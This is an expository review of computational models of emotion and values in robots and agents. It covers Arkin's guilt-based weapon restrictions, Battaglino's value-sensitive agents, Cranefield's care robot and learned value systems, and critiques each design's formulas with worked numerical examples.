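An earlier study, *A Domain-Independent Approach of Cognitive Appraisal Augmented by Higher Cognitive Layer* (Ojha, Vitale and Williams, 2017), did compare EEGS with people's judgements. Four people who did not know the purpose of the research wrote six scenarios containing 48 exchanges. The researchers then collected 153 survey responses. Some respondents rated how positive or negative each action would seem to its recipient, and these ratings were the input to EEGS. The others rated how likely the recipient was to feel each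 of eight emotions.

The researchers ranked the eight emotions by these ratings and counted how many places the program's choice was below the top. The average distance was 2.08 with ethical standards, 2.31 with blending and 2.42 with the strongest emotion. The standard deviations were all above 2 and the researchers reported no significance test, so the advantage of ethical standards could be due to chance. Their survey was about what a person would feel, which is different from what a robot ought to show.

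### Duties and consequences in one average

Ojha and colleagues claim that the Coefficient of Standard captures both duty-based and consequence-based ethics. They say it reflects duties because it includes standards for what the robot should do, and consequences because it also includes standards for how other people should treat the same person.

The claim about consequences is hard to accept. A consequentialist would compare what is likely to happen if the robot shows anger with what is likely to happen if it doesn't. Whether Paul may be angry with John is a different question. The formula doesn't predict how anyone would be affected, so the coefficient would be the same whether the robot's anger would briefly annoy John or terrify him.

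The claim about duties is more plausible, since a standard can at least express a duty. But averaging allows other people's standards to cancel that duty. Suppose the robot disapproves of its own anger at John by 0.8 but approves of three other people's anger at him by 0.5 each. The average is (−0.8 + 1.5) / 4, or about 0.18, so the formula favours anger. Under most duty-based theories, a nurse with a duty to stay calm would still have that duty even if three relatives were entitled to be angry.

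The changing standards cause a similar problem. Ojha and colleagues want a robot to restrain its anger at a small child who kicks it, because the child is too young to know better. Yet the standards have no entry for age or illness, and repeated kicks increase the robot's approval of anger. The coefficient is closer to a measure of social permission to express an emotion. A robot might need to track that, but it would also need a separate rule to protect children and patients.

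In EEGS, the standards determine the emotion, and how it affects the robot's conduct depends on what another designer connects to it. The emotion can control the robot's face and voice or feed into a decision-making program, which Ojha and colleagues leave to others to build. An inspector can read the standards to check why the robot showed anger on a particular day, but a manufacturer can't predict this at the time of sale because the standards will depend on how the robot's owners and their visitors behave.

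### Guilt as a veto

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech gave guilt direct control over which actions a robot may take. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype for military robots, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) explains how it works. A separate component, the ethical governor, checks each proposed attack against rules derived from the laws of war and blocks any that break them. The guilt mechanism deals with attacks that passed this check but did more harm than expected.

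Before it fires, the robot estimates the damage to civilians, friendly forces and buildings. Afterwards, it compares the estimate with what its sensors and people on the ground report. If the actual damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the robot's guilt increases by:

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the event's power to induce guilt, a weighted sum of different kinds of harm plus an adjustment by the operator. The robot's guilt threshold is *θ*. The scaling factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions. Criticism from human operators can also increase guilt.

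In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombs a target and expects no civilian harm, but two civilians die and the blast badly damages a nearby building. Each civilian death has a weight of 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed have a weight of 50 for each level of underestimation, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. With *a* at 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, and no threshold or adjustment, the increase is:

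0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Friendly casualties have infinite weight, so a single one raises guilt to its maximum. The published calculation has none and therefore contains 0 × ∞, which is undefined. A working program has to treat this product as zero.

Each class of the robot's weapons has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest threshold. With its guilt at 57.75, the robot loses its guided bombs. It attacks the next target with missiles, again kills more civilians than it estimated, and reaches the maximum guilt of 100. It then loses all its weapons but can still carry out reconnaissance. Guilt cannot decrease during a mission. Only a review after the mission, or an operator who explicitly takes responsibility, can restore the weapons.

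The program calculates guilt as a sum, but guilt works as a veto on the robot's conduct. Once the robot has lost its bombs, no target is valuable enough to restore them. However, guilt accumulates more slowly on missions of greater military importance. The same deaths and damage would have added 77 to the robot's guilt on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance.

In this design, guilt can only remove weapons, never add them, and an operator can rely on this without trusting the weights. The weights do determine when each weapon becomes unavailable, and Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose the values arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea.

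But removing options does not guarantee less harm. In the simulation, the less destructive missiles also killed civilians. Arkin and colleagues expect the design to work in other settings, such as the care of older people, but removing an option there can itself be dangerous. A care robot that has dropped a patient should perhaps lose permission to lift people, but someone else would then have to lift them. If the robot lost permission to call a doctor, the restriction would probably do more harm than the mistake that led to it.

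The trigger also excludes some cases in which people would expect guilt. If an attack killed exactly as many civilians as the robot had predicted, the robot's own assessment would add no guilt. Arkin and colleagues limit guilt to unintended effects, but people often feel guilty about harm they foresaw and accepted.

Whether the mechanism models guilt at all is debatable. It resembles penalty points on a driving licence, which accumulate until the driver loses the licence. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" is the name of a variable. They adapted their formula from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, in which the same expression gives the log-odds that a person feels guilty, not how guilty the person feels. That model also associates guilt with worry about the act and a wish to make amends, whereas the robot only loses options and does nothing for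 the people it harmed.

The laboratory built the guilt mechanism and ran it in several simulated scenarios. The design included a review process that would turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but the researchers had not implemented it or a method for learning the weights. They left out compassion because they had no usable models of it, and argued that a robot that obeys the laws of war already shows compassion in its conduct. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the ethical architecture.

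### Choosing between moral theories

A later paper, *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019), proposes a robot that consults Kant's ethics, utilitarianism and the theory of W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as doing good and avoiding harm, and that each can give way to a more important one in a particular case. When the three theories recommend different actions, moral emotions would help determine which one the robot takes.

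Suppose a child is upset after losing several games to a robot, and the robot could lose the next one on purpose. A utilitarian might approve, since the child would cheer up with little harm to anyone. A Kantian would probably object that the robot was deceiving the child. If the robot's empathy is strong, it might follow the utilitarian advice. Arkin and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the strength of empathy and of guilt, but they do not specify which emotion favours which theory, or how strong it must be, so nobody can calculate what the robot would do.

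The researchers planned to describe situations to 100 to 200 members of the public and record what people chose, rather than program the theories directly. Ethics experts would work out what each theory recommends in the same situations. The robot would then look for the stored case most like its own. The researchers would test each theory alone and then all three together, using small humanoid robots in games with children and in pill sorting with older adults, where deception might reduce frustration but could affect safety. The work had recently begun, and the 2019 paper reports no results.

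The case for this design is that philosophers have not agreed on a correct moral theory. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, which outlines the approach, suggests that a robot informed by several theories might avoid the disagreement and reason more like people. Penn State's project description, *Do the Right Thing*, adds that robots may need to adapt to changing norms.

But a rule for switching between theories is itself a moral position, and committed Kantians and utilitarians would both reject it. For Kant, lying is wrong however much empathy the liar feels, so a robot that avoids deception only while its empathy is low is not following Kant even when it tells the truth. The proposal might still match ordinary people's choices better than any single theory would, which is one of the things the researchers wanted to test.

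The machine would be less predictable, because the same facts could lead to different actions if the emotions differed. People could also exploit the rule. For example, if the robot loses on purpose when the child is distressed, the child has a reason to cry sooner next time.

### Ranking plans by moral stage

Shaheed and Cunningham, in *Agents making moral decisions*, let anticipated emotions choose between plans without adding them up. They draw on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed people of different ages about moral dilemmas and distinguished six stages of moral reasoning by the kinds of reasons they gave. The program covers stages 2 to 4 and links each to emotions that the agent can anticipate:

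| Stage | What matters | Anticipated emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Self-interest | Joy, distress |
| 3 | Other people's approval | Being admired, being reproached |
| 4 | Rules and standards | Pride, shame |

To compare two plans, the agent ignores the emotions that both would bring and chooses based on the highest-stage emotions that remain. In a version of "The Three Little Pigs", any house brings a pig joy, but building with brick also brings distress because it is hard work. A stage-2 pig therefore builds with straw or sticks. A stage-4 pig anticipates pride in a brick house and shame in a flimsy one, so it chooses brick despite the effort. A stage-3 pig chooses brick only if it believes that another pig will judge it.

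The published rule doesn't quite produce these results, because it requires the deciding emotion to belong to a higher stage than any emotion on the other side, and pride and shame both belong to stage 4. Reading "higher" as "at least as high" gives the behaviour that Shaheed and Cunningham report.

Because only the stage matters, the rule works without measuring how strong an emotion is. This makes the choice easy to predict from the agent's stage and standards, but no amount of distress can outweigh even slight shame. A stage-4 care robot with a standard against waking the doctor would leave a patient in agony until morning, unless another standard required it to call for help. To predict what a stage-3 robot would do, an observer would also have to know who the robot thinks is watching, since it would keep to the standard only in front of someone whose reproach it expected.

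Shaheed and Cunningham also tried to reproduce the story of the Pied Piper, in which villagers promise to pay a piper for removing their rats and then refuse. No settings produced the broken promise. The agents evaluate a whole plan before they begin it, so the villagers can't promise sincerely and change their minds later. Each agent also assumes that the others know how moral it is, so the villagers can't expect the piper to believe a false promise.

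## Deliberation with explicit values and expected emotions

Shaheed and Cunningham's agents compare plans by the kind of emotion each would bring but ignore its strength. A value-sensitive architecture accounts for strength by giving each moral value, such as honesty or loyalty, a priority that helps determine how proud or ashamed the agent expects to be. The agent adds up the expected emotions for each plan and picks the one with the best total.

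In *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (2013), Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo described a BDI agent that works in this way. They intended it for characters in interactive stories and for virtual companions that respond to people with empathy. They wanted to simulate how people reason about values in practice, so an agent that cares about honesty may still steal if it wants something badly enough.

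### From a violated value to a plan

The agent stores each value with a set of violation conditions and two numbers from −1 to 1, one for the value's priority and one for how much society shares it. One violation condition of honesty might be that somebody has taken another person's property. Honesty is at stake while the agent believes that such a condition holds.

The agent has individual goals, such as eating an ice cream, and moral goals, which are always to re-establish a value at stake. Each goal's conditions for success and failure are separate from those of any plan, so if one plan fails, the agent can keep the goal and try another plan.

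Suppose Max, a character in the paper's examples, is on his way to buy an ice cream when a robber attacks an old lady for her necklace. The program updates Max's beliefs, checks them against the violation conditions and marks honesty as at stake. Max adopts the moral goal of re-establishing honesty alongside the goal of eating an ice cream. The program then looks for plans to achieve either goal, working them out only in part to save computation. It predicts which goals each plan would achieve or make impossible, and which values the plan would re-establish or violate. From these predictions it forecasts four emotions: joy, distress, pride and self-reproach (called shame in later versions). The plan with the highest expected emotional reward becomes Max's intention, and he begins to carry it out.

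After acting, the agent observes what has changed and who caused it, and appraises the result. If Max has stopped the robber, he is proud, and the old lady, who has kept her necklace, is grateful to Max and reproaches the robber. Ten emotions can arise at this stage, including compounds such as gratitude and anger. Battaglino and colleagues add the intensities of a compound's parts, so a care robot with distress at 0.8 and reproach at 0.5 over a missed dose would have anger of 1.3.

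An action is praiseworthy only if the person doing it meant to re-establish a value, but it is blameworthy whenever it violates one, whatever the motive. Someone who trips the robber by accident therefore deserves no praise, even though walking off with the necklace by accident is blameworthy. The rules that generate the emotions don't fully match this definition, because they make an agent proud whenever its own action removes a violation, intended or not.

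### Asking or stealing

A year later, Battaglino, Damiano and Dias (2014), in *Telling the Difference Between Asking and Stealing*, built the agent in FAtiMA, an existing software architecture for emotional characters. They dropped the number for how far society shares a value, which leaves a simpler formula:

expected emotional reward = probability of success × (joy + pride − shame − distress) / cost

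Joy is the total importance of the goals the plan would achieve, and distress is the total importance of the goals it would make impossible. Pride is the total priority of the values the plan would re-establish, and shame is the total priority of the values it would violate. In the simplest case, the plan's cost is its number of actions.

In the story, Mary has a chocolate candy that she wants to give to her friend Tom. Boo and Charlie are very hungry, and each can ask Mary for the candy or steal it. Stealing is more likely to succeed but violates honesty, which is a high priority for Boo and a low one for Charlie.

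The figures here are invented. Eating the candy is worth 6 to both Boo and Charlie, and either plan has a disutility of 2. Stealing succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and asking with a probability of 0.5. Honesty has a priority of 8 for Boo and 1 for Charlie.

| | Boo (honesty 8) | Charlie (honesty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | 0.9 × (6 − 8) / 2 = −0.9 | 0.9 × (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.25 |
| Ask | 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5 |

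In the story, Boo asks Mary for candy and is distressed when she refuses. Charlie steals the candy and eats it, feeling strong joy and faint shame. Mary's anger at Charlie triggers a tendency to yell at him.

With these figures, the choice flips when honesty has a priority of about 2.67, so a character at 2.6 steals and one at 2.7 asks. This threshold is always four ninths of what eating is worth, so it isn't fixed for a given character. If the candy were worth 9 to someone hungrier, the threshold would be 4.

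Even Boo can therefore choose to steal in this design if the gain is large enough. Suppose her hunger raises the worth of the candy to 10 and Mary is so attached to it that asking has only a 0.1 chance of success. Stealing then scores 0.9 × (10 − 8) / 2 = 0.9 and asking scores 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.5, so Boo steals. Battaglino and colleagues accept this, since they expect Boo to refrain only as long as she isn't very hungry. This makes Boo a believable character, but few people would want a robot that handles a patient's money to make decisions this way.

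### Bad options and failed plans

Dividing a plan's total by its cost makes sense when the total is positive. It gives the reward per unit of effort, so an easy way of getting the candy scores better than a laborious one. When the total is negative, however, a higher cost improves the score. Boo's theft scores −0.9 at a cost of 2 but −0.45 at a cost of 4, even though the second theft takes twice the effort and violates honesty just as badly.

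Probability has a similar effect. If Boo's chance of successfully stealing the candy fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the score would rise from −0.9 to −0.3. This is partly reasonable, because a failed theft takes nothing from Mary. But if Mary caught Boo with a hand in her bag, Boo would presumably still be ashamed of trying to steal.

Both problems matter only when the agent has no decent alternative, such as asking, and every option has a negative total. The agent then favours plans that are laborious and unlikely to work, and it could even raise a bad plan's score by adding a pointless action. Subtracting the cost from the total instead of dividing by it would solve the cost problem, but the designer would then have to express effort and emotion in the same units.

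The forecast also leaves out the distress of failure, which makes honest but uncertain plans look more attractive than they should. Boo is distressed when Mary refuses, and the even chance of refusal was foreseeable, but the formula counts distress only over other goals that a plan would make impossible. If failing to get the candy also counted as a distress of 6, asking would score 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. Stealing would then be the better plan for anyone whose honesty had a priority below about 5.33, twice the original flip point.

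In the 2013 version, the agent divides by a plan's cost when it forecasts an emotion, but multiplies by that cost when it appraises the outcome. A plan that is certain to achieve a goal worth 6 at a cost of 2 has a forecast joy of 3 and brings an actual joy of 12. At a cost of 3, the forecast falls to 2 and the actual joy rises to 18. Each rule is plausible by itself, since people prefer to avoid effort and often take more pleasure in what they have worked for. But because the two rules calculate different quantities, the agent can't learn from errors in its forecasts.

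Both versions derive from an agent in *Emotional appraisal of moral dilemma in characters* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2012) that treated effort differently from both, multiplying the forecast by the number of steps in a plan. That agent could also recognise a moral dilemma, defined as a pair of plans in which each re-establishes the value that the other violates. *Agents with a Moral Dimension* (Battaglino, 2013) acknowledges that the 2013 agent no longer detects dilemmas explicitly and describes a plan to restore this ability.

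### Forty-two people and three stories

Battaglino and Damiano (2014), in *A Character Model with Moral Emotions*, compared the agent's choices with people's expectations. Forty-two Italians aged 23 to 65 read three short stories online, each with a picture showing how the main character ranked two values. Participants then imagined themselves in an acting class and chose one of two actions for the character, along with the emotions that would accompany it.

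In the first story, Wallace's cousin Charlie wants to take one of their uncle's prize roses for his girlfriend, and Wallace must decide whether to give him the key to the nursery. In the second, a classmate has spread lies about Tom and taken his post as director of the school newspaper. Tom finds proof that the classmate cheated in a test and can use it to humiliate him. In the third, Mark's wife has accepted her dream job in Rome just as Mark becomes a judge in New York, which has always been his dream.

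The last two columns of the table give the share of participants who chose the same action as the model, one for participants who ranked the two values as the character did and the other for those who ranked them differently.

| Character | Values and priorities | Model's choice | Same ranking | Different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Loyalty 8.5, honesty 7 | Give Charlie the key | 69% | 64% |
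| Tom | Justice 8.5, pity 7.5 | Take revenge | 82% | 81% |
| Mark | Happiness 8.5, family 8 | Stay in New York | 100% | 97% |

Overall, 81% chose the model's action. Participants' own values made no significant difference, which suggests they were reasoning from the character's point of view.

Practice with the task, rather than the quality of the model, may explain the rise from about two thirds of participants to nearly all. After each story, the website showed participants the model's answers and scored them on how well their own matched. Everyone read the stories in the same order, so by the third they had seen the model's answers twice. Battaglino and Damiano noticed that participants seemed to be learning how the game worked. They call the study preliminary and recommend a random order in future.

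The choices of action also provide little evidence about emotion. In all three stories, the model chooses the action that favours the higher-ranked value. A participant who used the picture to pick the action that served the top value would have agreed with the model every time, without thinking about pride or shame.

The study also did not test the whole formula. Every plan consisted of one action and was certain to succeed, so cost and probability did not affect the scores. This hid the problem with negative totals, which arises in two of the three stories. Wallace faces shame whatever he does. Mark's total for New York, leaving out society's view, is 8.5 for the judgeship, minus 8 for violating the value of family and 8 for losing the goal of living with his family, or −7.5. His total for Rome is 8 − 8.5 − 8.5 = −9. If staying took one action and moving abroad took two, Rome's score would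 rise to −4.5, and Mark would follow his family because moving took more actions.

The model matched participants' answers about emotions less closely. It predicts that Wallace will be ashamed of deceiving his uncle, and 47% of participants chose shame. But 26% chose pride, which the model doesn't predict. In the model, an agent feels pride only after restoring a value that has already been violated, and Wallace only prevents one of his values from being violated. Participants wrote that he would be proud of helping a friend, acting rightly or staying loyal to his uncle. Battaglino and Damiano find this reasonable and propose extending the model to cover protecting a threatened value.

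The other two stories also produced mismatches. The model predicts that Tom will be ashamed of his lack of pity as well as pleased and proud, but only 14% of those who chose revenge selected shame. For Mark, 33% selected hope, which no rule in the model could produce. Fewer selected distress, shame or remorse, which the model predicts. The paper concludes that participants' expectations met the model's predictions. That is fair for the actions, but it overstates the match for the emotions.

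### Choosing by values alone

If a designer renamed "shame" as "the penalty for violating honesty" in the formula that chooses Boo's plan, Boo would still ask and Charlie would still steal. The emotions make a difference only afterwards, when Mary's anger makes her yell. A designer who needs only the choice can leave the emotions out, and several designers have done so.

*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) uses arguments instead of a sum. The agent has an argument for following a plan if it promotes a value, and an argument that blocks the plan if it demotes one. Honesty would give the agent an argument that blocks the theft, and the agent could state it without first deciding how strong its shame would be.

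A care robot that orders dinner is the main example of Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, published in 2017. Their BDI agent tracks how well satisfied each value currently is and compares this with a target. Satisfaction fades over time unless the agent does something to promote the value. The agent chooses the plan that minimises the following sum over all values:

salience × (target − satisfaction after the plan)², counting only values that fall short of their target

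Salience is how relevant a value is to the current goal. Squaring the shortfall makes a shortfall of 20 count four times as much as one of 10, so the agent attends first to whichever value it has neglected most. In Battaglino's agent, by contrast, honesty keeps the same priority regardless of the agent's past behaviour.

One published result doesn't follow from this formula. In the paper's example, the user's satisfaction is 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability, with every target at 100 and equal salience. The paper gives pizza from a local shop as the best meal. Pizza changes the four values by 20, −3, −20 and 8.5, so the squared shortfalls add up to about 9,521. A frozen meal changes them by 10, 10, −7 and 15, which gives a lower total of 6,554. Desire is already above its target, and the frozen meal is better for the other three values, so no formula that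 penalises only shortfalls could favour the pizza. Either the example or the formula must contain a mistake.

The design suits honesty less well than values like health, which people pursue by balancing one meal against another. If an agent's honesty stood at 110 against a target of 100, a lie that lowered it by 10 points would add nothing to the sum, so the agent could lie freely after a run of honest behaviour. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025), which shares an author with the pizza paper, later defended this kind of balancing in some cases. It describes someone who drives to work in terrible weather and makes up for it by not using the car for a weekend trip, and argues that people need to live up to their values over a long period and can make compromises along the way. Such compromises are easier to accept for petrol use than for theft, since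 Mary gains nothing from Charlie's honesty towards other people.

### Values in agents that run on language models

More recent agents also mostly do without emotion. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, a household agent meant to find things to do when nobody has given it a task. It has seven values, each with a fixed weight. A language model proposes goals that would serve these values, and a second prompt asks for criticism of the proposal over several rounds. A conventional planning program then works out the actions needed to reach the goal or proves that it cannot be reached. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its gains on the seven values.

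In ten simulated scenarios, ValuePlanner gained an average of 17.08 points of value, against 11.91 for the best of four other agents. Without its rounds of criticism it scored 12.42, so they account for most of the difference. However, its behaviour reflected its assigned priorities no better than the other agents' behaviour did. On a measure of how well an evaluator could infer the priorities from the actions, it scored 0.80 and the others scored between 0.75 and 0.81. A language model did the scoring, though its judgements correlated strongly with those of 13 people.

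The seven values include little that most people would call moral. Zhang and colleagues started from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. Because the simulated home has no other people in it, they left out universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare, and merged care for others and rule-following into "stewardship", meaning looking after the home. The agent can trade tidiness against leisure, but it has never had to decide whether to take something that belongs to someone else.

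Stating a value in a prompt can change what an agent does. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), web-browsing agents received instructions that mentioned the user's values. One agent, told that its user valued tradition, reasoned that it should look for family-owned or long-established cafés and searched the descriptions for signs of them. Agents with the same value behaved alike on a given task, while those with different values diverged. *ValuePilot* (2025) also adapts an agent's decisions in domestic scenarios to individual users' value preferences.

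### The case for explicit values

A programmer can make an agent behave honestly without representing honesty, by never giving it a plan that involves stealing. Battaglino and colleagues object that such an agent can't reason about its values or weigh them differently as circumstances change. With explicit values, the same rules work for every character, and a designer can turn a character like Boo into one like Charlie by editing one number. The rules can also distinguish between emotions that depend on moral standards, such as guilt and shame, which EMA can't do because it lacks such standards.

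Cranefield and colleagues add that people's values stay fairly stable over their lives, so they give an agent a steady basis for decisions across unrelated tasks. A value such as health can guide both what a robot orders for dinner and whether it suggests walking to collect it. Values also make explanations shorter, since one value can explain many decisions that would otherwise each need a rule.

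There is some evidence that people like such explanations. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of why an agent had fetched coffee from a particular place. People preferred explanations that said what the agent valued about its choice, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's, to those that gave only its goal and beliefs. A second survey, about a software assistant, also found that mentioning what the agent valued was the feature most closely associated with a high ranking.

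However, explanations had to do more than name a value. In two of the three groups in the coffee study, the lowest-ranked explanation was only that this was the best coffee available. People wanted to know what made it better than the alternatives. The surveys measured which explanations people preferred, not whether those explanations helped them predict what the agent would do next.

None of this requires emotion. The argument for adding it is that a companion should understand and express what people feel when they make moral choices. That is a good reason to appraise actions afterwards, as Mary does, but a weaker reason to choose plans by the emotions they are expected to produce.

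### Who sets the priorities

A story's author decides how much Charlie cares about honesty, but a robot has no such author. Tzeng and Dignum list six groups whose values could deserve consideration: the robot's users, the people who deploy it, the people its decisions affect, the majority of society, vulnerable groups and policymakers. Cranefield's care robot gives the user's values precedence. This works for decisions about dinner, but a robot that looked after Charlie would adopt his view of honesty without taking Mary's into account.

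Letting society influence the priorities has its own dangers. The example given for the 2012 agent is a Greek tragedy in which Agamemnon's fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He gives his country a priority of 0.8 and his daughter's life 0.9. Each plan has two steps and a success probability of 0.5, which multiply to 1 and so don't affect the scores. Sacrificing her scores 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and saving her scores 0.1, so on his own values he saves her.

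The program then adds the priorities of others who share a value, weighted by how close they are to Agamemnon. Menelaus adds 0.8 to the priority of the country, Ulysses 0.4 and the fleet 0.24, which brings it to 2.24. Nobody else in the example shares his concern for Iphigenia. The sacrifice now scores 1.34 and saving her scores −1.34. Battaglino and Damiano meant to show how shared values intensify pride and shame, and the result fits the play. As a way of making moral decisions, though, the method lets a father sacrifice his daughter because more people close to him want the war than share his concern for her.

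The 2013 agent keeps a simpler version of this mechanism, which adds society's number to the agent's own priority. If an agent gives honesty a priority of 0.8 and its society rates honesty at −0.8, the sum is zero and the agent expects no self-reproach for stealing. Dropping society's number in 2014 removed this problem, at least from the simplified formula.

Another approach is to learn priorities from what people do. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In a firefighting scenario with two values, professionalism and proximity, their method recovered the weights almost exactly. In a route-planning scenario based on Shanghai's roads, it reproduced the agents' routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. Fast routes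 there also tend to use less fuel, so drivers who care about time and drivers who care about the environment often take the same route. A person's conduct may therefore not reveal which value guided it, and this would matter whenever the two values led to different choices.

Even a correct weight can mislead. In their introductory example, a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability chooses between two routes:

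| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower. If the same times were measured in units half as long, they would be −3.6 for the city and −4.2 for the motorway. The totals would then be −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver would go through the city. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until someone has fixed the units. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights need careful interpretation for this reason.

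Some designers avoid weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) distinguishes value systems that use numerical weights from those that only rank values. A strict ranking with honesty above eating would keep Boo from stealing however hungry she was, but it would also keep her from stealing a candy to save a life if she ranked honesty above saving lives. Tzeng and Dignum object to both approaches because rules have to settle in advance which value wins, and numerical functions have to anticipate every exception and combination. They add that the more important value doesn't always lead to the better choice. A parent who cycles to work for the sake of the environment may arrive late for a meeting and feel less motivated to support an environmental policy at the company, although the policy's benefits would far outweigh the harm of a car ride.

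### Values and their violation conditions

The agent's honesty consists of a name, one or two numbers and a list of conditions. If the list mentions only theft, Boo can tell Mary that Tom hates chocolate without any expected shame. If someone renamed the value to "respect for property", the agent would behave as before. The name helps people read the program, but it may lead them to expect more honesty than the list provides.

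The conditions are also all or nothing. The formula adds up the priorities of the values a plan violates, counting each value once. Stealing one candy and emptying the shop both violate honesty, so they produce the same shame, but emptying the shop produces more joy. Cranefield's agent and ValuePlanner avoid this by accounting for how much an action promotes or harms a value. The designer must specify these amounts for Cranefield's agent, while ValuePlanner uses a language model to estimate them.

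A list of violations captures little of what it means to live up to a value. According to Battaglino, an action is morally right if it re-establishes a value at stake and bad if it puts one at stake. An ordinary honest answer does neither, so by this definition it has no moral merit. Similarly, stopping a robbery brings pride, but locking the door to keep the robber out does not. The 2013 agent forms a moral goal only after it believes that a violation has occurred, although its 2012 predecessor also watched for violations it expected. The participants who thought that Wallace would be proud of his loyalty had an idea of loyalty that the list could not express.

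More conditions would fill some of these gaps, but people disagree about what the conditions should be. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also provides it with jobs. Its defenders and critics can both appeal to the good of the community, but they disagree about what violates that value. A designer who writes the conditions therefore takes a side in that disagreement.

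Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that, for a machine, a value is a label whose meaning comes from a function that measures how far something promotes it. They propose to learn that function from experts' comparisons instead of writing it by hand. In the firefighting simulation, the learned functions ranked pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98% of the time. But they assume that everyone in a society understands the value in roughly the same way, and the two sides in the factory dispute do not.

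Language models offer another way around the problem. The web agent had no list of conditions for tradition, but inferred from the word alone that a family-owned café would suit. An agent that interpreted "honesty" as well as this might classify a misleading remark about Tom's tastes as dishonest. However, an inspector could no longer read the violation conditions in advance, and would have to test the model to find out what it classifies as dishonest.

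## Whether the intensity of an emotion is a quantity

Designs that add emotion to other considerations treat its intensity as an amount. Suppose a care robot gives reasoning and emotion a weight of 0.5 each and has to decide whether to call a doctor against a patient's wishes. On reasoning alone, calling scores 0.6 and not calling scores 0.4. On emotion alone, the scores are 0.2 and 0.45. Calling totals 0.40 and not calling totals 0.425, so the robot doesn't call. Squaring the emotional scores gives 0.04 and 0.2025, which keeps them in the same order. But calling now totals 0.32 and not calling about 0.301, so the robot calls the doctor.

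A weighted sum needs more than an ordinal scale. If emotional intensities can only be ranked, both sets of scores describe the same emotions equally well, and the robot's decision depends on which set the designer happened to choose.

Resetting the weight would not solve the problem. Suppose the robot also faces a dilemma with the same reasoned scores but emotional scores of 0.7 and 0.85. With the original numbers, the option that reasoning favours wins by 0.65 to 0.625. After squaring the emotional scores, the robot would need a weight above 0.55 to keep its decision about the doctor and a weight below 0.46 to keep its decision in this second case. An interval scale avoids the problem because changing to another interval scale multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, which one new weight can offset.

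Programs that add up several emotions, or multiply an intensity by a probability, also need a scale with a true zero. Two feelings of guilt at intensity 1 total 2, which is less than a single feeling at 3. If the scale's starting point shifted so that every intensity was 2 points higher, the two would total 6 and the single one would be 5.

### Bergson's argument

In *Time and Free Will*, first published in French in 1889, the philosopher Henri Bergson denied that feelings have amounts. He argued that a larger number contains a smaller one, and a longer line contains a shorter one, but a strong feeling does not contain a weak one in this way. Someone in deep grief does not have yesterday's mild sadness plus more of the same. On his account, a growing feeling colours more and more of a person's thoughts and memories, so weak and strong feelings differ in quality.

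Pity is one of the book's examples. As it deepens, it passes from repugnance at suffering to fear, from fear to sympathy, and from sympathy to humility. A designer who recorded these stages as pity of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would be putting four different states on one scale.

Bergson thinks people speak of "more" pity or pain because they confuse the feeling with the size of its cause or of the bodily reaction that goes with it. If you push a pin harder and harder into one hand with the other, you feel a tickle, then a touch, then a prick, then a spreading pain. You also feel the pushing hand work harder, and you mistake this for an increase in a single sensation. Bergson thinks the intensity of violent emotions such as rage is largely the muscular tension that accompanies them. His argument would therefore rule out a robot's variable for pity but might allow one for physical agitation.

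Bergson's description of pity is persuasive, but his argument relies on the claims that a quantity must contain its smaller amounts and that a change of quality rules out a change of amount. Temperature is a counterexample to both. Warm water does not contain cool water, and steam differs in kind from cool water but is also hotter. Bergson's account also fits large changes better than small ones. A student who is slightly more nervous on the morning of an exam than the night before is not necessarily in a different kind of state.

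### The quantity objection

Bergson was one of several critics of Gustav Fechner, who had tried to measure sensations. In 1921 the psychologist Edwin Boring named their complaint the "quantity objection". The objection is that psychological attributes are not quantities, so no future instrument could measure them as quantities. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, finds four premises behind it and argues that none of them is conclusive.

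The premise closest to Bergson's is that an object's amount of a quantity must come from the amounts in its parts, as a planet's mass does. Larroulet Philippi rejects this because temperature and density would then not count as quantities. Each half of an evenly heated bath, for example, is as hot as the whole, so the bath's temperature is not the sum of the temperatures of its halves.

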